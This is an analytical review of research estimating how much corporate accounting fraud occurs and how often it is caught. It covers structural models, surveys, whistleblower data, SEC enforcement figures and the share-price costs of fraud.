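Suppose the published 22.3% is the share of companies flagged, and that 70% of fraudulent companies are flagged. The true share of fraudulent companies is then 0.6% if 22% of honest companies are wrongly flagged, but 20.5% if 10% are. Nobody can measure the rate of wrongful flags directly, because researchers have no large group of companies they know to be honest.

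The AUC of 0.78 doesn't help to choose between these cases, because both imply a believable accuracy for the model. If very few companies misreport, the model ranks offenders above honest companies about 78% of the time. If 22% misreport, many companies in the comparison group are hidden offenders, and a sanctioned company should outrank those only half the time. To produce the same AUC, the model would then have to rank offenders above honest companies about 86% of the time.

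Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) make the same point formally in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, a study of tax fraud in Greece. They show that if every offender has the same chance of escaping detection, changing that chance rescales the model's probabilities but leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged. They also tested their method on 100 artificial cases with 30 offenders, 10 of whom (33%) were hidden. Their model estimated the hidden share at 23%, hardly different from the 24% they had assumed before looking at the data.

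The same method did well at choosing whom to inspect when Bourazas and colleagues applied it to audit records from part of the Greek energy market. The tax authority had independently reinspected two of the six companies the model ranked as most suspicious and found both non-compliant. It then chose the other four for inspection. Two cases are not many, but they illustrate how a model can help find offenders without giving much idea of how many there are.

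Alawadhi and colleagues partly meet the base-rate objection by describing the 22.3% only as "potentially sanctionable". In 2020 they wrote that 7.2% of firms start "new programs of financial misrepresentation" each year, but by 2023 they called these potentially sanctionable reporting practices. If "potentially sanctionable" only means that a company resembles those that regulators have penalised, 22.3% is a reasonable estimate. But then 3.5% is not the chance of catching a fraud, because many of the companies in the denominator may not have committed one.

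Other classifiers, including three versions of a support vector machine (a machine-learning method for sorting cases into two groups), reached the same AUC of 0.78. This agreement makes the ranking more credible, but the other classifiers were trained on the same sanctioned companies and have the same base-rate problem.

Alawadhi and colleagues also estimate how far misreporting distorts share prices, including those of honest companies, which presumably fall because investors can't tell which accounts to trust. They estimate a company's expected cost of misreporting as well, based on the penalty and the chance of facing it. An error in the 22.3% would affect both estimates. If 2% of companies start misreporting each year instead of 7.2%, the same number of sanctions implies that regulators catch 13% of them, and the expected cost is 3.6 times as high. The paper is still a preprint, and a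 2025 version is titled *The prevalence and costs of undetected financial misrepresentation*.

### Separating cheating from catching

If fast-growing companies often appear in records of detected fraud, it may be because they cheat more or because people watch them more closely. A prediction model that treats committing fraud and getting caught as a single event can't distinguish between these explanations.

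Wang (2013) used two equations, one for the chance that a company commits fraud and one for the chance that someone detects the fraud if it does. The method, a bivariate probit, fits both equations at once to data that show only whether a company both committed fraud and was caught. It requires some characteristics that affect only whether a company commits fraud and others that affect only whether the fraud is detected.

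By themselves, such characteristics can show how much the chance of getting caught differs between groups of firms, but not how high it is. Suppose one industry pays employees to report fraud, and the payments affect how often fraud is caught but not how often it is committed. If the rate of known fraud is 2% in that industry and 1% elsewhere, the payments must double the chance of getting caught, but they might raise it from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. The model's estimate of the level therefore depends on the assumed shape of its probability curves.

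Nobody knows which shape real fraud follows. Hahn and colleagues tested how much the assumed shape matters by simulating 2,000 observations with known probabilities of cheating. Wang's model recovered these probabilities more accurately than their own method did when the data had the shape that Wang's model assumes, but it got them badly wrong when the data followed wavy curves.

Comparisons of fraud over time depend less on its estimated level. Wang, Winton and Yu found that companies start more frauds in booms. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to weaker monitoring and larger rewards for cheating, and the finding fits the peak in fraud they observed at the end of the dot-com boom.

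Hahn and colleagues assumed that the SEC discovers 30% of misconduct on average, after giving up on estimating the detection likelihood from the records. They also assumed that some companies are easier to catch than others. For instance, the company with the most press coverage was about six times as likely to have its misconduct discovered as a company with none. Their data covered 6,641 American companies, but only in their profitable years. They then varied some of their other assumptions, and in all eight versions of the model, no more than 15% of companies were cheating.

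If every cheating company had the same 30% chance of being caught, the 0.5% caught would imply that only 1.7% were cheating. The top of Hahn and colleagues' range is 15%, partly because they let the chance vary between companies. Where detection is unlikely, each known case represents many hidden ones. The range therefore depends heavily on how unevenly the SEC catches offenders.

The assumptions can even change which companies seem more likely to cheat. Companies with plenty of cash seemed less likely to cheat until Hahn and colleagues assumed that having cash makes misconduct harder to discover. Under that assumption, those companies seemed more likely to cheat.

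They describe their result as consistent with an early draft of the Andersen study, but it doesn't independently support that study, because the 30% they assumed is close to the study's own estimate. They conclude that "there is only so much information in the available data" and that the rest comes from assumptions about detection.

### Inferring fraud from executives' incentives

Zakolyukina uses a structural model. She describes a chief executive's decisions mathematically and estimates the unknown quantities from data. The executive's pay and career depend on the share price. He can raise the price by misstating earnings, and he gains if he leaves before it falls back. The effect lasts only until the next earnings report, and old misstatements unwind over time, so he must decide each year whether to add new ones. If the company discovers the misstatement and restates its accounts, he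 may lose his job and part of his wealth.

She then looks for the chance of detection and size of penalty that would lead simulated executives to produce the pattern of restatements seen at American companies from 2003 to 2010. Some restatements correct honest mistakes, so she treats the misreporting as more likely to be deliberate when the restatement discloses a serious problem, such as wrongly recorded revenue.

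The result is a 2.95% chance of detection in each year of misstating. Over five years, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.0295)⁵ = 13.9%,

and over ten years it is about 26%. Celentano, Choi and Coyle (2026), in *Consequences of Misreporting*, estimate 2.1% a year, or about 10% over five years, from a model in which companies inflate their profits to raise money more cheaply. It is mildly reassuring that two different motives lead to similar answers. The studies are not fully independent, though, because both use restatements collected by the same data company, Audit Analytics, and Zakolyukina shared her code with Celentano and colleagues.

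In Zakolyukina's model, executives who are caught lose an average of 8.53% of their retirement wealth. With a 13.9% chance of detection, the expected loss over five years is 1.2%. If only the 15% of caught executives who are dismissed bear the loss, as her introduction suggests, the expected loss is about 0.2%. With so little to lose, an estimated 60% of executives in the model misstate earnings at least once. She estimates that between 2% and 22% start in any given year.

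The 60% estimate counts executives who ever misstate, by any amount, which helps explain why it is so much higher than the 10% from the Andersen study. Most of the amounts are probably small. The average misstatement inflates the share price by 2.02%, and the average inflation across all executives is 0.77%. If honest executives' share prices are not inflated, dividing 0.77 by 2.02 suggests that about 38% of executives were misstating at a typical moment. Celentano and colleagues also get about 38%.

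The model's main weakness is that it has to infer the chance of detection, which nobody can observe. It uses the value that makes its simulated executives behave most like real ones, so a wrong account of why executives cheat would produce a wrong estimate. Some executives may stay honest because they think lying is wrong, and others may lie to save a company they founded. The model can represent these motives only by changing the penalty or the reward.

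Zakolyukina's estimates also changed between versions. Her doctoral thesis, *Measuring intentional manipulation* (2012), put the chance of detection at 9%, the share of manipulating firms at 63% and the loss of wealth at 1.5%. In the published paper, the loss is almost six times as large, but the share of manipulating firms is nearly the same. Dyck and colleagues quote different figures for her work, a 73% share of manipulating firms and a 6% likelihood of detection. The 6% could be her annual rate compounded over two years, roughly the length of the Andersen window. The 73% matches neither the thesis nor the published paper and may come from a draft in between.

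### Asking finance chiefs

A survey of chief financial officers doesn't depend on fraud being caught, because they know how companies prepare their accounts. Dichev, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal interviewed 12 chief financial officers and surveyed another 169 at public companies and 206 at private ones, according to Audit Analytics' *The Misrepresentation of Earnings; by Dichev et al*. The typical answer was that one company in five intentionally misrepresents its earnings.

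This is close to the 22.3% from Alawadhi and colleagues, but the two figures don't support each other, because the survey asked about misrepresentation within the accounting rules. IR Impact's *One in five firms intentionally misrepresents earnings, say CFOs* (2016) reports that the finance chiefs thought about 10 cents of each dollar of earnings at such companies was misrepresented, and that a third of these companies were understating their earnings. A company might do this to save profit for a worse year. Regulators would have no reason to punish most of this misrepresentation, and the companies would not need to correct their accounts.

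The other weakness is that the finance chiefs gave opinions about other companies. They may underestimate their rivals' honesty, or generalise from a few people they know. They do at least know what to look for. They most often mentioned a gap between earnings and cash flow as a warning sign.

A newer survey asked executives about their own conduct. According to Illinois CPA Society's *Gauging the True Rate of Corporate Earnings Manipulation*, Vandenberg and colleagues questioned senior executives at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, about five categories of earnings management between 2018 and 2023. The answers surprised the researchers, as most people had assumed that executives would never admit to it. Executives asked about themselves don't have to guess what rivals do, and those who lie probably do so to look more honest, so their admissions are more likely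 to understate the problem than overstate it. But earnings management is broader than fraud, and some of it is legal.

### The estimates side by side

The table shows what each estimate counts. The annual rates for the Andersen study and Alawadhi and colleagues are conversions that assume the chance of detection is the same every year.

| Study | Offence | Who has to catch it | Chance of getting caught | Share offending | Companies and period |
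|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Misapplied accounting rules and frauds that auditors expose | Auditors, the company or other outsiders | 33% in 25 months (about 18% a year) | 10% a year for securities fraud | Large American companies, 1998–2005 |
| Zakolyukina | Deliberate misstatement of earnings | Anyone whose discovery leads to a restatement | 13.9% in five years (2.95% a year) | 60% of chief executives at least once | American companies, 2003–2010 |
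| Celentano and colleagues | Deliberate overstatement of profits | Anyone whose discovery leads to a restatement | 10% in five years (2.1% a year) | About 38% a year | American companies, 2003–2019 |
| Alawadhi and colleagues | Misreporting that regulators could sanction | A regulator, which must also impose a sanction | 3.5% eventually (about 1.1% per year of misreporting) | 22.3% a year | Listed companies of all sizes |
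| Hahn and colleagues | Misconduct that would lead to an SEC release | The SEC | 30%, by assumption | At most 15% a year | Profitable American companies, 2004–2010 |
| Dichev and co-authors | Intentional misrepresentation within the accounting rules | Nobody | Not estimated | About 20% | Opinions of finance chiefs |

Much of the gap between one third and 3.5% comes from whether a regulator must act for a fraud to count as caught. If a company corrects its accounts and pays its shareholders but no regulator acts, the Andersen study can count the fraud as caught, while Alawadhi and colleagues count it as unsanctioned. Among large companies, restatements are about five times as common as SEC releases. If a third of misreporting leads to a restatement and a fifth of restatements lead to an SEC release, the SEC acts on about 7% of misreporting. This estimate is rough, because some releases involve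 no restatement, but it explains most of the gap. False alarms in the prediction model could easily account for the rest.

The structural models are harder to reconcile with the Andersen study because all three studies rely mainly on restatements. Over the same 25 months, Zakolyukina's annual rate implies a 6% chance of detection and Celentano and colleagues' implies 4%, compared with 33% in the Andersen study.

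For the 6% and 33% estimates to both be right about the same misstatements, the new auditors of Andersen's clients would have had to miss more than 80% of what was hidden. That is hard to believe for large frauds, given how much the auditors had to fear from signing false accounts, but believable for small misstatements, which an auditor might not notice or might let pass as immaterial.

The two rates are compatible if larger misstatements are more likely to be detected. Suppose 85 out of 100 misstatements are minor and each has a 1% chance of being discovered within two years, while the other 15 are serious and each has a 33% chance. About 6 of the 100 would be discovered, 5 of them serious. A researcher who counts every misstatement gets a detection rate of 6%, and one who counts only the serious ones gets 33%.

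*Fraud Power Laws* supports the idea that a fraud's size matters. It models a manager who doesn't know how good his monitor is. Each year that he escapes detection, he becomes more confident that the monitor is weak, and the fraud grows. Very large frauds are therefore more common among detected cases than one might expect, while those too small to count as material go unnoticed. If this is right, the constant annual rate that both structural models assume describes any particular fraud poorly.

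The rates also differ because the studies define misconduct differently. The Andersen study's restatements include honest mistakes, which should be easier to find because nobody is hiding them. Both Zakolyukina and Celentano et al. try to include only deliberate misstatements. But the Andersen study's estimate for frauds that auditors exposed was 0.29, not significantly higher than its estimate for restatements, so honest mistakes probably don't explain much of the difference.

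The one-third figure is therefore the better guide for a company considering a serious accounting fraud, because it comes from frauds and errors that people found. For small deliberate misstatements, 2% to 3% a year is the best estimate available, though it depends on a model of motives that nobody can check directly. The 3.5% figure is best used only for questions about regulators, and is probably too low even for those.

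### Has detection changed since 2003?

Most of the Andersen evidence predates the full effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Dyck and colleagues' later counts give some indication of what happened afterward. Between the end of November 2001 and the end of 2003, restatements revealed misapplied accounting rules at 6.1% of the large companies in their sample. The figure was 18.4% in 2004 to 2006, as the Act began to take effect. Between the same two periods, the share with an SEC release fell from 2.1% to 1.9%, and the share with a qualifying class action fell from 2.3% to 2.2%.

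Some of the jump in restatements may have occurred because the second period may be up to a year longer and the first count excludes misstatements that began after November 2001. Even so, companies and auditors seem to have become much more willing to correct accounts. The records that come closer to fraud show no matching rise. Either the extra restatements were mostly errors, or fraud fell while detection rose, and these counts can't show which.

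The structural estimates don't establish whether detection has weakened either. They fall from 2.95% a year for 2003–2010 to 2.1% for 2003–2019, but the periods overlap and the models differ. Estimating the same model separately for the years before and after 2010 would be a much better test, but nobody has done this.

Counts of SEC releases are especially misleading for recent years. Hahn and colleagues noticed that misconduct seemed to become rarer towards the end of their data, and attributed this to the SEC acting years after the misconduct.

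Stricter enforcement may also lead managers to replace misreporting with other harmful decisions. *Information versus Investment* (Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina, 2022) uses data from 1999 to 2015 to model managers who can either misreport earnings or distort real investment. Zakolyukina said in Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies* that executives "use the other" tool when lying becomes riskier. A manager who can no longer invent profits can cut research spending to reach the same target. The accounts would then be accurate, but the company would be worse off, and no record of misconduct would include the cut.

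## Who uncovers fraud, and what whistleblower data show

A figure such as the Andersen study's one third averages over everyone who might expose a fraud. An employee may report it, a journalist may investigate, or an auditor may refuse to sign the accounts. Each needs some knowledge of the fraud and a reason to speak up. Knowing who exposes fraud helps explain what makes detection more likely.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) identified who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. The study appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, years before their Andersen study, and is still the usual starting point.

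### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 frauds

The study began with 2,171 securities class actions filed between 1996 and 2004. Keeping only American companies with at least $750 million in assets left 501. As in the Andersen study, it dropped dismissed suits and small settlements. It also dropped cases in which the wrongdoers were outsiders, such as share underwriters, which left 230. A reading of the remaining cases then removed 14 in which the company could not have known that its optimistic statements would prove wrong.

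For each case, Dyck and colleagues searched about 800 news articles to find the person or organisation that first prompted the fraud's exposure. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous as Enron's whistleblower, but they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, which had questioned Enron's accounts earlier.

Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the dates the researchers chose, so they had probably identified when the fraud came to light in most cases. It was harder to be sure who had uncovered it. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the journalist would get the credit, so the count for employees is probably too low.

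In 64 of the 216 cases (30%), the company revealed the fraud itself, usually after a change of management or during a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, up to a cap.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
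| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees exposed 17% of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves. The SEC and auditors, whose job includes looking for false accounts, together exposed only the same share. Of all 216 cases, employees exposed 12% and the SEC less than 5%, though people often quote the 17% figure for employees as a share of all fraud.

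The figure for short sellers is the least certain. Dyck and colleagues directly identified only five cases in which a short seller exposed the fraud. They added 17 more because short selling in the three months before the revelation was more than three standard deviations above normal. They had originally credited ten of those 17 to the company itself.

Short sellers have reasons to hide, since companies may sue them, so some of the recoding is probably right. But a short seller may also bet against a company on a correct hunch without exposing anything. Short sellers' true share could be between about 3% and 15%.

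### Why so few people speak up

Employees, industry regulators and analysts come across evidence of fraud through their normal work, while lawyers and SEC officials have to look for it. This helps explain why employees expose more frauds than any other group. But few frauds are possible without several employees knowing, which raises the question of why they don't expose far more.

Employees who report fraud usually suffer badly for it. Among those whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or sharply changed their responsibilities. Others had to leave their industry or their town. In 37% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous.

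Selling the information is also hard. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit by selling its shares short, until he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. He then approached a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government. All he got was a small consulting contract from the lawyer.

Auditors face a similar problem. In half of the 16 cases where an auditor exposed the fraud, the company changed auditors that year or soon afterwards. The figure was about 15% when another outsider exposed it, and 5% among large companies generally. Exposing fraud didn't clearly help auditors win new clients either.

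Of the 17 journalists whose careers Dyck and colleagues followed after they exposed a fraud, three had a better job a year later and none had a worse one. Among their colleagues in similar posts, 10% had a better job and 12% had a worse one. The sample is small, but the result fits the media's larger role in big cases, because a scoop about an obscure company does little for a journalist's career.

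All these comparisons cover only people who chose to report fraud. Those who stayed silent presumably expected worse consequences, so a typical employee who spoke up would probably fare worse than these cases suggest.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was meant to protect whistleblowers' jobs. Employees exposed 21 of 114 frauds (18%) that ended before the Act and 5 of 38 (13%) that ended after it. These figures give no sign that the protection led employees to expose a larger share of frauds, but with only five later cases they can't rule out a moderate effect. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, whom Dyck and colleagues cite, found 137 allegations of financial fraud in complaints that employees had made under the Act. No court had tested most of these allegations.

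Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, or from 7 cases to 9. The Act made auditors more independent of management, which may have made them bolder. But during part of this period, new auditors were reviewing the books of Andersen's former clients, so some of the rise may have been temporary.

### Paying people to report fraud

The False Claims Act rewards people who report fraud against the US government, such as a hospital chain billing Medicare (public health insurance for older people) for treatment it never gave. The whistleblower sues on the government's behalf in a *qui tam* suit and receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

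Three such suits in the 2009 study had paid out, for $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The awards averaged $46.7 million but went to only two people, since Dyck and colleagues list the same man for both of the smaller ones. The cases took between five and ten years.

Only industries that sell a lot to the government offer much chance of such a reward, so Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare with all other industries. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) and 19 of the 135 others (14%).

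This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. An exact test, which suits small numbers better than the paper's test, puts the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance alone at about 1%. But the result depends on seven cases, and if Dyck and colleagues had credited two of them to someone else, the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

They checked several other explanations:

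- **Groundless claims.** Rewards might encourage employees to invent frauds. But judges dismissed, or companies settled cheaply, a smaller share of suits in healthcare (13 of 30) than elsewhere (272 of 471).
- **Regulated industries.** Employees might speak up more readily where public safety is at stake. Adjusting for whether an industry is regulated left the healthcare effect intact.
- **Flatter companies.** Employees with fewer layers of management above them may see more of what executives do. They did expose more frauds in such industries, but this didn't account for the healthcare result.

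A bigger doubt is that the Act pays for reporting false bills to the government, so fraud on shareholders may come out only as a by-product, as with the price-fixing at Sotheby's. An accountant who knows that her employer is inventing sales to private customers would get nothing under the Act. The healthcare result is therefore good evidence that paying people encourages them to talk, but weaker evidence about how many false accounts a similar reward would uncover.

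In a broader test of incentives, the study estimates that a financial reward makes a potential whistleblower 23 percentage points more likely to be the one who exposes a fraud. This test adds less than it seems to, because the people it counts as having such a reward are healthcare employees and short sellers, and most of the short-seller cases come from the recoding described above.

The Justice Department reported more than $2.9 billion in False Claims Act settlements and judgments for fiscal 2024, and whistleblowers filed 979 new suits under the Act that year. Most of this money concerns fraud against the government, so these figures are a poor measure of how often companies deceive investors.

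### The SEC's reward scheme

Congress extended whistleblower rewards to securities fraud in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Someone who volunteers original information that leads to a successful SEC case with penalties above $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

A whistleblower receives an award only if the agency collects money from the defendant. In one fiscal 2025 case, a whistleblower identified key witnesses and explained complicated transactions to agency staff but had received nothing because the defendant had not paid.

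When the largest possible award would be no more than about $5 million, the SEC normally pays the full 30%. It pays less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025 it cut four awards for involvement and eight for delay. Without the reduction for delay, employees would have a reason to wait, because penalties tend to grow with the fraud.

A whistleblower can sue under the False Claims Act even if the government declines to join, but only the SEC can bring the case that leads to an SEC reward. The value of the SEC scheme to an employee therefore depends on how many cases the SEC brings, and that number has fallen sharply. The table uses figures from Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026). Standalone actions are new cases, excluding proceedings that follow from an earlier case or penalise late filing. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

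| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All enforcement actions | 784 | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Standalone actions | 501 | 431 | 303 | 235 |
| Money ordered | $4.9 billion | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Whistleblower awards | about $600 million | $255 million | about $60 million | over $158 million |

The record sum for 2025 is misleading. According to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026), $14.9 billion of it came from a judgment over Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme, a much older case. The SEC also closed 1,095 matters that year without bringing an action.

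Few of these actions concern company accounts. King & Spalding's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts accounting, auditing and company reporting at 10% of that year's actions, or about 46. For 2026, Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that less than 7% of standalone actions were against public companies or their subsidiaries. That is at most 16 cases, while the United States has thousands of listed companies.

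The SEC's leaders say the programme is more focused and that the number of cases is not the best measure of it. The fall in cases isn't evidence that companies have become more honest. It should also reduce punishment more than exposure, since the SEC was the first to expose only about one in 15 of the frauds in the 2009 study. But if employees expect fewer cases, they will also expect fewer rewards, and some who would have reported fraud may decide it isn't worth the risk.

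### Why a count of tips is not a detection rate

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and, according to Legal 500, about 26,000 in fiscal 2026. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips and everyone else sent about 15,000, so the totals are an unreliable measure of how much fraud employees notice.

Senders classified about 3,000 of the 2025 tips, or 11%, as concerning corporate disclosures and finances. Comparing these with the roughly 46 actions over accounts and audits suggests that about 1.5% of reported frauds lead to a case. This percentage is not a fraud's chance of being caught, for several reasons.

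Many tips are mistaken, and several may concern the same fraud. Cases also take years, so most of the 2025 actions presumably began with earlier tips or with no tip at all. Most importantly, a fraud that nobody reports adds nothing to either number, so the 1.5% would stay the same even if employees at a thousand more companies kept quiet about false accounts.

The number of tips can also change without a change in the amount of fraud. In *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, Jarvis (2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers attribute a surge of tips to artificial intelligence. A tool that makes complaints easier to write will lead to more of them, both good and bad.

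Awards are no better as a measure. They more than doubled between 2025 and 2026 while enforcement actions fell by a quarter, because the SEC pays them for cases it has already won. A single large award can also change the annual total.

### Do whistleblowers change what companies do?

Four later studies come closer to measuring cause and effect.

Berger and Lee (2022) tested whether Dodd-Frank's whistleblower rewards deterred accounting fraud. Some states already had their own False Claims Acts, which let whistleblowers claim a reward if fraud harmed the state, including through shares held by its pension funds. Companies in which these funds had invested faced paid whistleblowers before 2010, so the new federal scheme should have affected them less.

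Berger and Lee used these companies as a comparison group and estimated that the scheme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at other companies by roughly 12% to 22%. The main doubt is that pension funds don't choose shares at random. If the companies they avoid were becoming more honest for other reasons, such as the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act, the estimate would overstate the effect of the rewards.

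Wilde (2017) studied companies whose employees had complained to the federal government of retaliation for reporting wrongdoing. For at least two years after the complaints, these companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies. The complaints may have deterred misconduct, but employees are most likely to complain when misconduct is at its worst, and some of it would have subsided anyway. Wilde also inferred misreporting from indirect signs, which companies under suspicion may have learned to hide.

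Call et al. (2018) compared enforcement cases over false financial statements that involved a whistleblower with those that did not. The whistleblower cases began sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. Whistleblowers may have caused these differences by providing good inside evidence. But employees may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway. Adjusting for the recorded severity of a case can only partly correct for this.

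Stubben and Welch (2020) studied employees' internal reports using more than a million records from a firm that runs company hotlines. Companies one standard deviation above average in hotline use went on to have about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and to pay about 20% less in settlements over three years. A busy hotline is therefore not in itself a sign of a dishonest company. Managers who encourage reports probably also run their companies better in other ways, so installing a hotline at a badly run company may achieve much less than these figures suggest.

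Berger and Lee's design is the best of the four at separating cause from coincidence, because Congress, not the companies, decided when the rewards would start. Their result is also the most useful here because it concerns how much fraud companies commit rather than how known cases end. A 12% to 22% fall in fraud is worthwhile but leaves most of it in place.

### What fraud examiners report

Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each examiner described the largest case they had completed between January 2024 and September 2025, provided they were reasonably sure who was responsible.

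Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common source. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employees' tips therefore uncovered about 24% of all the frauds, twice the 12% that employees uncovered at large listed companies.

That difference probably arises partly because the survey covers fraud against employers, who have good reason to welcome tips. In 90% of the cases, the culprit had stolen or misused the employer's assets.

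The median fraud lasted 12 months before someone detected it. Frauds that involved false accounts, 6% of the cases, lasted a median of 24 months, close to the 1.9-year average for securities class actions in the Andersen study's data.

Neither figure gives the annual chance of getting caught. Suppose 100 frauds begin, 20 are detected after about a year, and the other 80 never are. The median time to detection is still about a year, because the survey covers only the 20 that were detected.

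Organisations with a hotline or similar channel took a median of 11 months to detect a fraud and lost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at those without one. This fits Stubben and Welch's findings, but here too, well-run organisations may simply be more likely to have hotlines.

The survey's best-known figure, that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, is the examiners' opinion, not a total calculated from the 2,402 cases. Nobody can check it against accounts because it includes undetected fraud. Examiners know a lot about fraud, but they mostly see organisations where it has happened, so they may overestimate it elsewhere.

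The ACFE then applies the 5% to the world's annual output of about $111 trillion to get a global loss of more than $5.5 trillion. This total would be wrong even if the 5% were exactly right, because the 5% is a share of revenue, not output. Total revenue includes the value of steel both when a mill sells it and when a carmaker sells the car, while output includes it only once.

The estimate is also a poor guide to what companies gain by deceiving others, because it covers what organisations lose as victims of fraud. A firm that loses 5% of its revenue to dishonest employees and suppliers is worse off, so the figure does not show what an honest rival gives up by not committing fraud.

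### From who catches fraud to how much is caught

The healthcare result does not measure how much rewards raise the likelihood of detection. The hypothetical figures below show why. Each column starts with 100 frauds.

| | No rewards | Rewards, employees expose more | Rewards, others expose less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed by employees | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| Exposed by others | 30 | 30 | 7 |
| Employees' share of exposed frauds | 14% | 41% | 42% |
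| Detection likelihood | 35% | 51% | 12% |

The second and third columns both match the healthcare data, but the detection likelihood rises by almost half in the second and falls by two thirds in the third. The third column is hard to believe, since nothing suggests that analysts and journalists are that much worse at spotting fraud in healthcare. A case between the two is quite possible, though, because analysts exposed only one of the 17 healthcare frauds, and employees may sometimes have been first to report a fraud that someone else would soon have found.

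The evidence suggests that people who come across fraud at work expose more of it than regulators who have to search for it, and that money makes them more willing to report it. Legal protection alone has no clear effect on how many report it. A company's chance of being caught therefore depends partly on how many people know what it is doing, so firms with few employees may be less likely to be caught.

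Lawsuits, tips and examiners' cases exist only when somebody spoke up or investigated, so they don't show how many frauds those people keep quiet about.

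## What fraud costs: penalties, destroyed value and transferred value

When a fraud comes to light, the company usually loses much more in market value than it ever pays in fines. Economists use that loss to estimate what fraud costs. The best-known total, $830 billion a year for the United States in 2021, comes from the Andersen study by Dyck and colleagues. They combined their estimate of how many companies commit fraud with two earlier studies of share prices. The total covers shareholders' losses, including value that went to other people.

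### Splitting a fall in share price

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation that the SEC and the Justice Department brought between 1978 and 2002. The regulators fined only 47 of the companies, and the median fine was $890,000. Settlements of shareholders' lawsuits cost more than the fines, and the two together averaged $23.5 million per company.

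The study measured the fall in value by comparing each company's share return with the market's on every day that brought news of the case. The first news, such as a company admitting to irregularities, brought an average one-day fall of 25%. News of an investigation brought a fall of 14%, and each later step by a regulator about 7%. Adding up these days gives an average loss of 38%, or $397 million, for the 384 companies with enough data. The study leaves out the days in between because the average case lasted more than four years, and much else happens to a company in that time.

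Part of the fall only removes the inflation that the false accounts added to the price. Suppose investors value companies in an industry at 1.5 times their book assets, so a company with $100 of book assets is worth $150. If it invents another $10 of assets, its value rises by $15 to $165, then falls back to $150 when the truth comes out. Karpoff and colleagues estimate this correction by multiplying each company's largest annual write-off of assets after the fraud by the industry's typical ratio of market value to book value.

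They then subtract the correction, the fines and the settlements from the total fall. The remainder is their estimate of the *reputational penalty*, the loss a company suffers because customers, suppliers and lenders offer it worse terms.

| Part of the fall | Total for 384 companies | Share | Per dollar of inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of inflated accounts | $37.4 billion | 24.5% | $1.00 |
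| Fines | $5.0 billion | 3.3% | $0.13 |
| Shareholder settlements | $8.6 billion | 5.6% | $0.23 |
| Reputational penalty | $101.5 billion | 66.6% | $2.71 |
| Total | $152.5 billion | 100% | $4.08 |

A company that inflates its value by $1 loses that dollar when it gets caught, plus another $3.08. The reputational penalty is about 7.5 times the legal penalties. Among the 194 companies that survived the case as independent firms, the reputational penalty was even larger, at $3.83 per dollar of inflation.

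### Does the remainder measure reputation?

The reputational penalty is calculated as a remainder, so it includes every loss that the other categories miss. Karpoff and colleagues acknowledge that it includes the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new controls, which are real losses, though "reputational" describes them poorly.

A bigger problem is that false accounts can make investors expect fast growth and pay more for the company. The company above has $100 of real assets and $10 of invented ones. If the false accounts also persuade investors to value it at twice its book assets, its price rises to $220. When the truth comes out, the price falls $70, back to $150. The method counts $15 of this fall as correction and $55 as lost reputation, even if every customer and lender stays on the same terms.

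Karpoff and colleagues test for this by assuming that the market-to-book ratio was 50% higher, and the reputational penalty is still more than five times the legal penalties. Doubling their estimate of the correction would leave a reputational penalty of about $64 billion, or 42% of the total fall. For the reputational penalty to disappear, the correction would have to be 3.7 times their estimate. The correction in the example above is 4.7 times as large, so this could happen at a company with a very inflated price, but it seems too large an error for the whole sample.

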